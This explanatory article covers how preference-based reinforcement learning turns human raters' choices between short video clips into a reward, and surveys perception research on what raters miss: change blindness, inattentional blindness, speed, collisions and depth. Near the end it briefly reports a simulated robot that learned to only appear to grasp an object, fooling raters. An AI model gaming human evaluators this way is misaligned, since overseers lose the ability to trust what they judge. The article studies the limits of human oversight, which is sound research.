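# What human raters notice and miss when they judge clips of agent behavior

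## How does a choice between two clips become a reward?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, game character or other program when nobody can write a formula for good behavior. People watch pairs of short videos of the program at work and choose the better one in each pair. Software then estimates a numerical score that would explain their choices, and the program practices until its behavior scores highly. Researchers have trained simulated robots, programs that play video games and real humanoid robots this way. The same idea, with text in place of video, became a standard way to tune chatbots.

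The method depends heavily on what the raters notice. When OpenAI announced an early version in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it warned that the results are only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviors look correct.

An *agent* is a program or robot that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent observed and did over a stretch of time, and a *clip* is a short video rendering of part of a trajectory. A *rater*, often a paid contractor, watches two clips and judges which shows better behavior. This judgment is called a *pairwise comparison*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a numerical reward at each step, such as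 points in a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. Where no such reward exists, a *reward model* fitted to raters' judgments can assign a numerical reward to the agent's behavior.

### Two clips and four possible answers

The standard version of the procedure dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER, an earlier system that trained an agent using a person's repeated scores of its actions. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead because they found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring.

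The agent starts by acting at random. Software picks two short clips of its recent behavior and shows them to the rater. In the 2017 experiments, clips of simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds and clips of Atari games lasted about 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps of play. The two clips almost never start from the same state, so the rater usually compares behavior in two different situations.

Most of the raters were contractors, who got a page of general instructions with one or two sentences about each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raters were to choose the clip in which the robot's center moved to the right, and the height of the center broke ties. In general, raters were to "select the one in which better things happen" and judge only events they saw in the clip. Raters of Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game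 is about.

Some of the rules are hard for a viewer to apply. An Atari clip that might contain a single frame of the agent dying counts as definitely bad, while a clip that begins after the death counts as average play. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to keep a green dot close to a red one, a clip where the dots are close for part of the time and far apart for the rest counts as worse than one where they stay a medium distance apart throughout.

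The rater uses the arrow keys to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Watching two 1.5-second clips one after the other takes 3 seconds, so raters had little time to rewatch them. Human raters made about 700 comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

Choosing left or right puts all the weight on that clip. A tie splits the weight evenly, which pushes the reward model toward giving both clips the same total reward. "Can't tell" removes the pair from the data. A rater who feels lost can press "can't tell", but a rater who misses the only difference between the clips without realizing it will press "tie", and the data will record the clips as equally good. The Atari instructions also asked raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum.

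Once fitted, the reward model replaces the environment's score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward, the changed policy produces new trajectories, and the rater compares clips from them. All of this runs at the same time. To choose which pairs to ask about, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the raters' answers and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

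People have to keep answering questions about new clips as the agent changes. On Pong, a reward model fitted only to early clips sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to very long rallies. With new questions throughout training, the method could teach behavior that is hard to specify. Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but judged the resulting flip much less elegant.

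### The formula between the answer and the reward

The reward model gives a number to each step, but the rater gives one answer about a whole clip. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the numbers over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, then

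$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the first clip's total is 3 and the second's is 2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This means raters should pick the first clip about 73% of the time. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same result because only the difference counts. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%.

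That last figure is too confident, because people sometimes hit the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. The 2017 version therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. The prediction for totals of 3 and 2 becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the difference.

Fitting reverses this calculation, using the known answers to estimate the unknown rewards. The software adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the answers as closely as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With totals of 3 and 2 and the 10% allowance, the penalty is 0.35 if the rater chooses the first clip and 1.23 if the rater chooses the second. Repeated answers in favor of the second clip therefore bring the two totals closer together or reverse their order.

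A rater's choice doesn't show which moment in a clip earned the preference. One keypress covers 25 steps of an Atari game, so it takes many comparisons to work out which steps mattered. Even then, as Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips and don't determine a unique reward for each step. They narrow the possibilities by penalizing rewards that are large or change abruptly.

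### What the formula takes for granted about the rater

Adding up the rewards from each step assumes that raters take every step into account, even those they missed while looking elsewhere. A total of 3 over 25 steps can come from 0.12 at every step, or from 3 at one step and 0 at the other 24, and the predicted choice is the same in both cases.

The formula also ignores order, so a stumble at the start of the clip lowers the total reward as much as the same stumble at the end. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that they use no discounting (the common practice of giving later rewards less weight), and that this can be read as modeling a person who is indifferent about when things happen. They add that a discount would have been just as reasonable. Nayak and colleagues do use one, so their formula describes a rater who gives more weight to earlier steps. With their factor of 0.9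 per step, the eleventh step of a clip counts about a third as much as the first.

The formula allows for raters' mistakes, both inconsistent answers on close pairs and a fixed share of random ones. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rater similarly. The person estimates each clip's worth, random noise shifts each estimate, and the clip with the larger one wins. Such errors average out as answers accumulate, but errors that always lean the same way do not. If raters never notice a robot arm scraping the table, they will answer as though scraping didn't matter, and more answers will only reinforce that error in the reward model. Spurious correlations enter the reward model the same way. These are links between a feature and the labels that hold in the training data but are not what makes behavior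 good.

The formula also puts everything on a single scale. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one trajectory it grabs the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula and drops the toast. Neither is obviously better overall, but the formula turns the rater's choice into a difference between two totals. In the paper's method, raters name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the trajectories on each one separately. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with a separate score for each criterion.

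### Where people judge clips now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods for judging robot behavior. Some estimate whether a task is done or how far along it is, and some learn from an AI model's comparisons instead of a person's. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, pairwise comparison is still used, but learned or simulated judges now do some of the judging.

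When people still make the comparisons, a small number of them can strongly influence the reward. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to pack boxes, insert bottles into a carrier and pass plates from hand to hand. One expert gave all the human feedback, comparing 100 pairs of recorded attempts and marking which attempt in each pair did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 propose 12 sequences of step-by-step rewards for every attempt. They kept the sequences whose totals, again simple sums over time, best agreed with the expert's choices, and trained a reward model on those. After two rounds of fine-tuning with that reward model, the robot's success rate was close to 100%.

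The experiment by Nayak and colleagues is closer to the 2017 method. They collected 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated robot driving around obstacles, and the rater tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, which made them directly comparable. In a small test on four scenes, adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

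Other groups collect clip judgments to grade agents that have already been trained. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank policies from more than 8,500 comparisons by crowdworkers who watched pairs of simulated robot videos. *RoboArena* (2025) ranks seven policies from more than 600 paired trials on real robots. For *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used human raters where no automatic check was available. They watched videos of the game-playing agent and judged whether it had completed the task, with five ratings per video. The rewards for that agent's self-improvement came from Gemini, Google's AI model, not from these raters.

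Raters have also compared generated videos on a much larger scale, though these clips come from a video generator and don't show an agent choosing actions. In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had 40 trained annotators compare the motion quality of 5-second videos, judging whether bodies kept their proper shape, whether objects touched and moved plausibly, and whether things stayed stable from frame to frame. The result was 84,597 labeled pairs. The researchers discarded ties and settled disagreements by majority vote, so a flaw that only one annotator caught could leave no trace in the labels.

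### The chain from clip to reward

Information about an agent's behavior can be lost at several points before the behavior is turned into a reward. The first is the clip itself. The 2017 robotics tasks came with penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed them because a person cannot see a torque in a video. The reward model used the robot's observations and actions, which included inputs the rater never saw. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the score display because it would have shown the reward directly.

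The rater still has to notice what is in the clip. The expert in the humanoid study watched each pair side by side and in sync, from three camera views, so there were as many as six moving pictures to follow. Even a rater looking in the right place may miss something, since a frame of an agent dying can pass in a fraction of a second. The rater then has to weigh what they noticed, as with the dirty toast and the dropped toast, and reduce that judgment to a keypress.

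The reward model is fitted to those keypresses. Unless the rater also gave reasons, the data don't record where they looked, what they noticed or why they chose as they did. A rater who saw the toast fall but chose that clip anyway leaves the same label as one who chose it without noticing the fall.

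## What do viewers miss in a moving scene?

A rater who missed the toast falling would probably be surprised to hear about it. *The hazards of perception* (Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which people said confidently that they would spot certain changes in a scene, but few of those who then took the test spotted them.

Psychologists have studied what people miss in photographs, films, software tutorials and conversations on the street. None of the participants were rating agents, so the results show what raters could miss but not how often they miss it.

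### Why people take in less than they think

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Farther out, fine detail, color and motion are harder to make out, and clutter makes this worse. A letter off to one side may be easy to read on its own but hard to identify when other letters crowd around it.

Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, describes an experiment that tested how far from the point of gaze people can see a change in a picture. Viewers already knew what would change and where, but had to keep their eyes fixed some distance away. They could see some changes from 10 degrees away, which is about 10 centimeters on a screen at normal desk distance. The changes that had taken people longest to find in an ordinary search were visible only when viewers fixed their eyes much nearer to them. A rater who watches two clips side by side always has this problem,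 because looking at one clip leaves the other in peripheral vision.

The eyes make up for this by jumping to a new spot three or four times a second. People take in very little during each jump. The pause between jumps is called a *fixation*, and a rater has time for about four to six of them in a 1.5-second clip.

Attention is limited too. In experiments on *multiple-object tracking*, viewers are shown which shapes to follow in a set of identical ones, then try to keep track of them as all the shapes move around. Pylyshyn and Storm's 1988 experiments led many researchers to conclude that people can follow only about four objects at once. Rosenholtz points out that even this is demanding, because a viewer following four shapes out of nine has to tell the right set from 125 wrong ones. Other researchers think the limit depends on how hard each object is to follow. The parts of a robot look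 different from one another and move together, so four is only a rough guide for clips. Still, a video of a two-armed robot packing a box can easily show more than four moving things.

Visual memory has a similar limit. In a standard test, viewers see some colored squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, sometimes with one color changed. They do well with a few squares and worse with more than about four. A rater who watches two clips one after the other has a harder version of this task, because they must compare the second clip with their memory of the first.

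### Change blindness

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change in a scene when something hides or distracts from the moment of change. Normally a change draws the eye because it causes a flicker or movement at one spot. A blink, an eye movement, a camera cut or a blank screen can hide that signal. The viewer then has to compare the scene with their memory of it.

In one common test, a photograph and an altered copy alternate on a screen with a brief blank between them. Simons and Levin report in *Change blindness* (1997) that viewers found almost none of the changes the first time the pictures alternated, and still hadn't found many of them after nearly a minute. Without the blank, they found the changes easily.

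Simons and Levin also tested whether people notice when the person they are talking to is replaced. An experimenter stopped a pedestrian to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. The two experimenters differed in height, build, haircut, clothes and voice, yet only half of the pedestrians noticed the swap. Those who noticed were students of about the same age as the experimenters. When the experimenters repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers, fewer than half of the students noticed. Simons and Levin think the students registered "a construction worker" without taking in the features that distinguished the two experimenters.

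The same two psychologists made short films with deliberate continuity errors (Levin and Simons, *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, 1997). In some, a different person replaced the only actor across a camera cut. About two-thirds of viewers (67%) missed this, though they could accurately describe what the actor had done. Viewers told to look for changes had little trouble seeing the swap.

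Simons and Levin conclude that people retain the gist of a scene from one view to the next, but few of its details. If so, raters will have the most trouble noticing differences that don't change the gist. For example, two clips of a robot putting a cup on a shelf have the same gist, even if the cup tilts far enough to spill in one of them.

### Inattentional blindness

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while paying attention to something else. For example, a rater might watch a robot's gripper so closely that they never see its elbow knock over a bottle. Change blindness differs in that it involves comparing two views. A rater might see how the robot grips the cup in both clips without realizing that the grips differ.

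In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris (1999, *Gorillas in our midst*) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds. Only 54% of viewers noticed her.

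Half of the videos layered separate recordings so that the people looked partly transparent. In the ordinary videos, 67% of viewers noticed the unexpected visitor. Among viewers who only had to count passes, 64% noticed, compared with 45% of those who had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. Viewers following the black team noticed the black gorilla 58% of the time, compared with only 27% for those following the white team.

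Simons and Chabris then made a version in which the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. It was on screen for nine seconds, and 6 of 12 viewers missed it. The group was small, but the result is close to those from the main experiment.

Viewers who didn't report the gorilla probably failed to notice it, rather than noticing it and forgetting it before they were asked. In an earlier experiment that Simons and Chabris review, Becklen and Cervone stopped a similar video while the woman with the umbrella was still in the middle of the screen. Only 7% of these viewers reported her, compared with 35% of those who watched the whole video. However, Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports newer evidence that people can have some awareness of an object they don't knowingly see, so some of the people who "missed" the gorilla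 may have registered something.

Experience does not remove the problem. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The study found inattentional blindness even in these experts, who were doing a familiar task. Raters who have judged thousands of clips may likewise become better at finding the faults they look for without becoming better at noticing others.

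### Missed changes in recordings of software

Raters judging agents that operate computer programs watch screen recordings. The closest evidence comes from *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn* (Levin, Seiffert and colleagues, 2018), which tested change blindness in software tutorials.

In the first experiment, 80 students watched four narrated recordings of someone using Google Forms or Google Sheets, each about four to six and a half minutes long. Each video contained one change unrelated to the lesson. In one, three icons in the middle of the screen turned into other icons. In another, an area of a graphic changed color. The researchers placed the changes near whatever the lesson was about at that moment, but not right on it.

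The researchers told the students that each video would contain a visual change, that a beep would accompany it, and that they would have to report the change afterward. At the moment of change, the screen went blank for a tenth of a second and the beep sounded. The blank hid the flicker that would normally give a change away, but viewers knew from the beep when to look, a cue that raters of agent clips don't get.

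The students still missed about half of the changes. The paper gives a detection rate of 57%, although its counts for the separate videos work out to 47%. The change to the icons was the hardest to notice, and only 13 of 78 viewers saw it.

A second experiment, with 80 new viewers, used better-rehearsed videos with fewer distractions. The average detection rate fell to 24%, but rates for individual videos ranged from 2.5% (2 of the 80 viewers) to 57%. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how likely people are to notice a particular change.

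Levin and colleagues used an eye tracker to check whether viewers missed the changes because they never looked at the items that changed. Viewers had often looked at an item and still missed the change. The researchers drew a rectangle around each changing item and timed how long the viewer's gaze fell inside it before and after the change. The table gives the results of the first experiment.

| Time spent looking at the item, both before and after the change | Missed changes | Detected changes |
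|---|---|---|
| At least 1/6 second | 60% | 56% |
| At least 1/3 second | 40% | 34% |
| At least 1 second | 12% | 2.7% |

Viewers who missed a change had looked at the item about as much as those who noticed it. In 40% of missed changes, though, viewers had barely looked at the item before the change, after it, or both, so failing to look could explain those misses.

In the most extreme case, 78 of 80 viewers missed a change even though they had looked at the rectangular area where it occurred for an average of about 7 seconds beforehand and more than 8 seconds afterward. They may have spent some of that time looking at other things in the area, but they had plenty of opportunity to see the change.

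In the first experiment, people who noticed a change often spent longer looking at the new version of the item. They may have kept looking after they noticed something odd, so this doesn't show that looking longer helps them notice changes.

The researchers also showed viewers two versions of each item and asked which one had been in the video. Viewers who had noticed the change chose correctly 92% of the time, and those who had missed it 75% of the time. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. People who missed a change therefore seem to have remembered something about the item, though one version may have looked like the more natural choice.

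Missing the changes made no measurable difference to how well people learned the lesson. A rater could likewise follow everything an agent was trying to do, and answer questions about it correctly, without noticing that a setting had changed on the same screen, so testing whether raters understood a clip may not reveal what they missed. Noticing and understanding could be more closely linked for short clips, however. In a separate online experiment with 45-second excerpts, Levin and colleagues found that people who noticed more changes also learned more.

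### Jumps in a continuous film

Viewers can also miss a gap in an action. Upadhyayula and Henderson (2023), in *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing*, used silent, minute-long clips from *1917*, a war film with no visible cuts. Their software ran three copies of each clip at once, with slightly different starting points. When the viewer's eyes made a fast movement, the software switched copies, so the film jumped forward or backward. Viewers knew about the jumps and pressed a button whenever they noticed one.

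In the first experiment, 30 viewers missed 28% of jumps of half a second or one second. In the second, 29 viewers missed 19% of jumps of one or two seconds. They almost never pressed the button when there was no jump. The 19% figure is less reliable because the researchers had to discard 54% of the data from that experiment, mostly due to eye-tracking problems.

Forward jumps were harder to notice than backward ones. In the second experiment, viewers caught 89% of backward jumps but only 73% of forward jumps, and they caught two-second forward jumps hardly more often than one-second ones. Upadhyayula and Henderson suggest that viewers anticipate what will happen next, so a forward jump shows them something close to what they expect, while a backward jump repeats something they remember seeing.

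Two seconds is longer than a whole clip in the 2017 robotics experiments. If a recording drops frames while a robot reaches for a cup, the rater may see a smooth reach and not realize that a wobble is missing. The film experiment probably overstates this risk, since it timed every jump to coincide with an eye movement. Frames can drop at any moment, and a viewer whose eyes are still is more likely to notice the jump.

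### Is the detail missing, or is the question too hard?

Researchers disagree about why people miss so much. One explanation, called *coherence theory*, is that people form a stable representation only of the parts of a scene they attend to. If something changes elsewhere, they have nothing to compare it with. Howe and Webb (2014) point out in *Detecting Unidentified Changes* that if this theory is right, anyone who detects a change should also know what changed.

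Howe and Webb showed ten people pairs of photographs of the same woman, separated by a one-second blank. In most pairs, one of nine things had changed, such as her glasses, hat or lipstick. Out of 100 changes, viewers on average detected 73 and correctly identified 60. For the other 13, they knew that something had changed but chose the wrong item. Howe and Webb calculated that guessing would account for about 9 of these, leaving about 4 that viewers seem to have sensed without identifying. This is a small effect in a small group, but it counts against the strict version of coherence theory. Howe and Webb think people also keep track of overall properties of a scene, such as its brightness.

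Rosenholtz proposes instead that people take in a good deal from the whole scene but lose certain kinds of detail. In this account, peripheral vision summarizes each patch of the scene with a large set of statistics, such as how often horizontal edges appear near vertical ones. The patches get larger farther from the point of gaze. In a picture of a street, viewers can tell from the summary that people are waiting at a bus stop, but it is too coarse for them to read a sign or count the cars.

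Rosenholtz adds a second limit, on how complex a decision the brain can make at once, because the limits of peripheral vision can't explain why people miss things they look at directly. What people perceive depends on the question they are trying to answer, even if they aren't aware of asking one. Someone following a conversation in a film is answering questions about the conversation, which may not include whether a woman is still wearing her scarf. Counting passes uses capacity that could have gone toward noticing a gorilla. Rosenholtz acknowledges that the exact nature of this limit is unclear, which makes this part of the theory harder to test.

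The two theories make different predictions about a rater who compares two clips of a robot arm moving a cup and watches only the gripper. In one of the clips, a bottle at the edge of the table has fallen over.

Under coherence theory, the rater has no stable representation of the bottle in either clip, so they can't compare the bottles. If the clips otherwise look alike, the rater will probably press "tie". Asking them to pay attention to the bottle should let them compare the bottles. If they notice a difference, they should be able to say what it is.

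Under Rosenholtz's theory, the rater has a coarse impression of the whole table. They might feel that one clip looks messier without knowing why, and that feeling could affect their choice. If the bottle is small or surrounded by clutter, paying attention to it might not be enough, and they would have to look at it directly. They should also do better answering one simple question, such as whether anything fell over, than judging safety, speed and smoothness at once.

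The tutorial experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A supporter of coherence theory can say that viewers looked at the icons without attending to them. Rosenholtz can say that viewers were busy answering questions about the lesson. A third possibility is that people store both versions of an item and never compare them. Levin and colleagues cite an earlier film experiment in which people who missed a change recognized the original item as well as those who noticed it. But in their own tutorials, people who missed a change were worse at recognizing the item, so Levin and colleagues think a weaker memory of it was at least part of the cause.

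### What carries over to rating clips

Raters have an advantage over the pedestrians and the people counting passes, because they expect the two clips to differ. Knowing to look for changes helped viewers of the actor swap a great deal. But viewers of the tutorials and of *1917* were also told to look, and they still missed between 19% and 76% of the changes.

Many raters can also replay a clip, while most viewers in these experiments saw each change only once. A second viewing lets a rater look somewhere else, but it won't help much if they follow the same gripper again. In the experiments with alternating photographs, people saw the same change repeatedly for nearly a minute and still missed it. Raters who work as fast as those in the 2017 experiments will rarely replay a clip.

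The miss rates from these experiments don't apply to raters comparing clips of an agent. Most of the experiments measured how many people noticed a single planted change or unexpected event. Two agent clips usually differ in dozens of ways, so a rater can easily find a difference. It is harder to work out, without being told, which difference should decide the comparison.

Knowing what to look for can make viewers miss other things. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events, he writes in Smithsonian Magazine's *But did you see the gorilla*. Similarly, a rater who has learned that a robot often drops things may watch its fingers in every clip and miss its elbow hitting a bottle.

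## How well can people judge speed, contact, depth and intent from video?

A rater who looks at the right part of a clip still has to judge what is happening there, such as whether an arm is moving too fast or whether a gripper has touched a cup. Researchers have measured how well people make similar judgments about moving dots, colliding balls, animated jumps, soccer matches and police footage. None of the viewers in these studies were rating agents.

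### Speed and acceleration

People are good at telling which of two things is moving faster. According to *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, they can reliably detect a speed difference of 4% to 7% under a wide range of conditions. A viewer could tell a gripper moving at 20 centimeters per second from one moving at about 21.

Showing two clips side by side shouldn't make speed much harder to judge. *How does the human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?* reports that the distance between two moving patches made little difference to how well people compared their speeds. People did worst when the patches moved slowly, so raters could have more trouble comparing robots that do slow, careful work.

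Viewers in these experiments could compare one speed with another, but de'Sperati and Baud Bovy gave viewers nothing to compare with in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match* (2017). They showed 125 students ten minutes of a match, and 100 of them saw it 4% or 12% too fast or too slow. Afterward they asked the students whether anything had seemed strange, first in general and then about the color, shape or motion. Nobody noticed the change in speed.

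The researchers then had the students choose between "too slow" and "too fast". They estimated from the answers that people need a speed change of about 18% to notice it reliably, though the data were consistent with anything from 10% to 73%. When 100 of the students later judged short segments, knowing the question was about speed, the threshold fell to about 9%. Students who knew more about soccer did no better.

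A rater can compare two clips of the same robot, so a difference in speed between them should be fairly easy to see. But if the software plays both clips 10% too fast, the rater has no clip at the correct speed to compare them with and may not notice. What people have just watched also changes what speed looks normal. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, describe experiments in which, after people watched slow motion for a while, real-time action could look up to 30% faster than it was.

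Acceleration is much harder to see than speed. The lowest estimate is that an object's speed has to change by about 25% before people notice the change. *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth using constant world and retinal speeds* describes other estimates that are far higher. In one experiment, people watched a ball and said whether it was accelerating, slowing down or moving steadily. They noticed acceleration half the time only when the final speed was 2.3 to 3.2 times the initial speed. For a gripper that starts at 20 centimeters per second, the lowest estimate means a final speed of 25 centimeters per second, and the ball experiment implies 46 to 64.

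One explanation is that the brain's visual areas don't seem to contain neurons that respond directly to acceleration, so people would have to infer it by comparing an object's speed at different moments. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, a paper about how people judge fly balls, describes evidence for this. The amount of acceleration people can detect depends on the movement's duration and average speed, and neither should matter if people sensed acceleration directly.

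A rater might therefore think a robot arm is moving toward a person's hand at a steady speed when it is gradually speeding up. But most of these experiments used constant acceleration, so they don't show how well people notice sudden jerks. Jerks are probably easier to see, and raters may be judging by them when they call a movement smooth or rough.

### Collisions, jumps and throws

A simulated robot can benefit from a mistake in the simulator's physics, such as a collision that pushes it forward too hard. To catch this, a rater has to notice that the movement is physically wrong.

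O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, tested how large such errors can get before people object. They animated a ball hitting a stationary one and altered what happened next. Viewers pressed one of two buttons to say whether each collision looked natural or distorted. The software made the next error larger or smaller depending on the answer, to estimate the size of error that viewers accepted half the time. Each set of experiments had only 14 or 15 viewers.

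On average, viewers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between contact and the second ball moving, which is almost two frames of video at 30 frames per second. They were also more willing to accept balls that left the collision too fast than balls that left too slowly.

Viewers accepted much larger errors in the direction of the striking ball than in the direction of the struck ball. O'Sullivan and colleagues assume that viewers were paying attention to the struck ball. If so, a rater who watches a cup after a robot knocks it may not notice that the robot's arm rebounds in an impossible direction.

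Spin was harder to judge than movement in a straight line. In one experiment, where the ball hit a block or a more complicated shape and set it spinning, viewers accepted larger errors and complained about the difficulty more than in any other task. The researchers had told them to assume everything had the same density, but viewers can't see density in a video, and a spin that is wrong for one density can be right for another. Earlier experiments by two of the same researchers suggested that a random spin can hide a faulty collision and sometimes looks more believable than the correct result.

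In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to animations of people jumping. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Viewers seem to tolerate extra speed after a collision but notice extra acceleration in a jump, so errors toward faster movement are not always easier to miss.

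In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors in Ballistic Motion* (2008), Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard found that people were more sensitive to some errors in a character's jump when the character looked more human. Raters might therefore spot a faulty jump more easily in a humanoid robot than in Hopper, the one-legged robot from the 2017 experiments. The 2008 results also suggest that seeing the character prepare for the jump may help people notice errors. A clip of 1.5 seconds may start too late to show that preparation.

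Raters can also be wrong about what correct motion looks like. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people have misconceptions about when a thrown object accelerates and where it moves fastest. Without air resistance, a ball thrown upward slows until it reaches the top of its path, then speeds up as it falls. A rater who expects something else could mark down a correct throw.

### Changes that disappear when things move

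Movement can also hide other changes. Suchow and Alvarez (2011), in *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change*, showed people objects that kept changing in color, brightness, size or shape. When the objects moved, they seemed to stop changing. This effect, called *motion silencing*, persisted even when viewers paid attention to the objects and knew they were changing. Viewers could still correctly judge what an object looked like at a given moment.

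Unlike the missed changes in films and photographs, the change that Suchow and Alvarez studied is not hidden by a cut or blank screen. *Background motion silences awareness of foreground change* (Suchow, 2011) reports that the faster the objects move, the less noticeable the change is.

Researchers have proposed more than one explanation. An article on cogsci.nl suggests that each neuron that detects color changes responds to only a small part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A moving dot keeps passing from one neuron's area to the next, which makes its color change harder to detect. This fits the finding that people see the changes much more easily when they follow the dots with their eyes, which keeps each dot's image in roughly the same place on the retina.

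In *The "motion silencing" illusion results from global motion and crowding*, Turi and Burr (2013) attribute the effect instead to the whole group's shared motion and to crowding, the difficulty of making out an object with others close by. They tested this by putting a ring of changing dots between two other rings that moved in a similar way.

Both explanations suggest that raters are less likely to miss a change when they follow a single object that stands apart from others than when many similar things move together. For example, if a robot carries a tray of drinks across the screen and one glass is slowly leaking, a rater may not see the level fall. They could still notice at the end that the glass is emptier, if they remember how full it was at the start.

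### Touching, or just in front?

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, and one of the things it loses is distance. Take a point that is X meters to the right of the center of the camera's view, Y meters above it and Z meters away. In the simplest model of a camera, the point appears in the picture at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where f is a number that depends on the lens and the resolution. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged. All the points along one line of sight therefore land on the same spot in the picture, so the position of that spot can't show how far away any of them is.

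Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1 meter from a cup. A gripper 8 centimeters wide moves away from the camera toward the cup and stops 2 centimeters short. It is 81.6 pixels wide in the picture, but would be 80 pixels wide if it had reached the cup. Few raters would notice a difference of less than 2 pixels, and they would need to know how wide the gripper should look. From an identical camera 1 meter away at the side, the gap would be 20 pixels wide and easy to see.

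If the gripper covers part of the cup, the gripper must be in front, though the overlap doesn't show by how much. A gap between an object and its shadow can show that the object is above the table. The best evidence of contact is often what happens next, because a cup that rises with the gripper is probably in its grasp. A clip that ends as the fingers close doesn't show this. A flat screen also gives both eyes the same picture, so raters can't judge depth from the slight difference between the two eyes' views, as they can in person.

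O'Sullivan and colleagues showed viewers collisions in which the second ball started moving before the first one reached it, leaving a gap. In one experiment, viewers saw the gap from the side. In another, the researchers turned the view by almost 90 degrees, so that one ball hid all but the most extreme gaps. Viewers accepted far larger gaps from the second viewpoint.

If a grasp and a near miss look the same from a single camera, raters can't consistently prefer the grasp, however carefully they look, so their comparisons can't reliably teach a reward model the difference. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot had learned to only appear to grasp an object. The three camera views in the 2026 humanoid experiment gave the rater a better chance of seeing such failures.

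### Seeing goals in movement

People readily see purpose in movement. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students to describe what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people.

Raters are likely to see goals in a robot's movements too. An arm that drifts toward a cup looks as if it is reaching for the cup, even if the policy moves the arm to that side of the table every time, so a rater might give the robot credit for trying. The 2017 instructions guarded against this by telling raters to judge only the events they saw in the clip, but an impression of purpose can shape what people think they saw. *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* (McDonough and Bach, 2023), which studied human actions, reports that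 people expect others to take efficient paths to their goals and that this expectation biases how they perceive the action.

Time pressure may make raters more likely to mistake unintentional behavior for intentional behavior. Tidoni (2025) describes a theory that people see behavior as intentional by default and need extra time and mental effort to recognize it as unintentional. Raters who answer as quickly as those in the 2017 experiments may not have that time.

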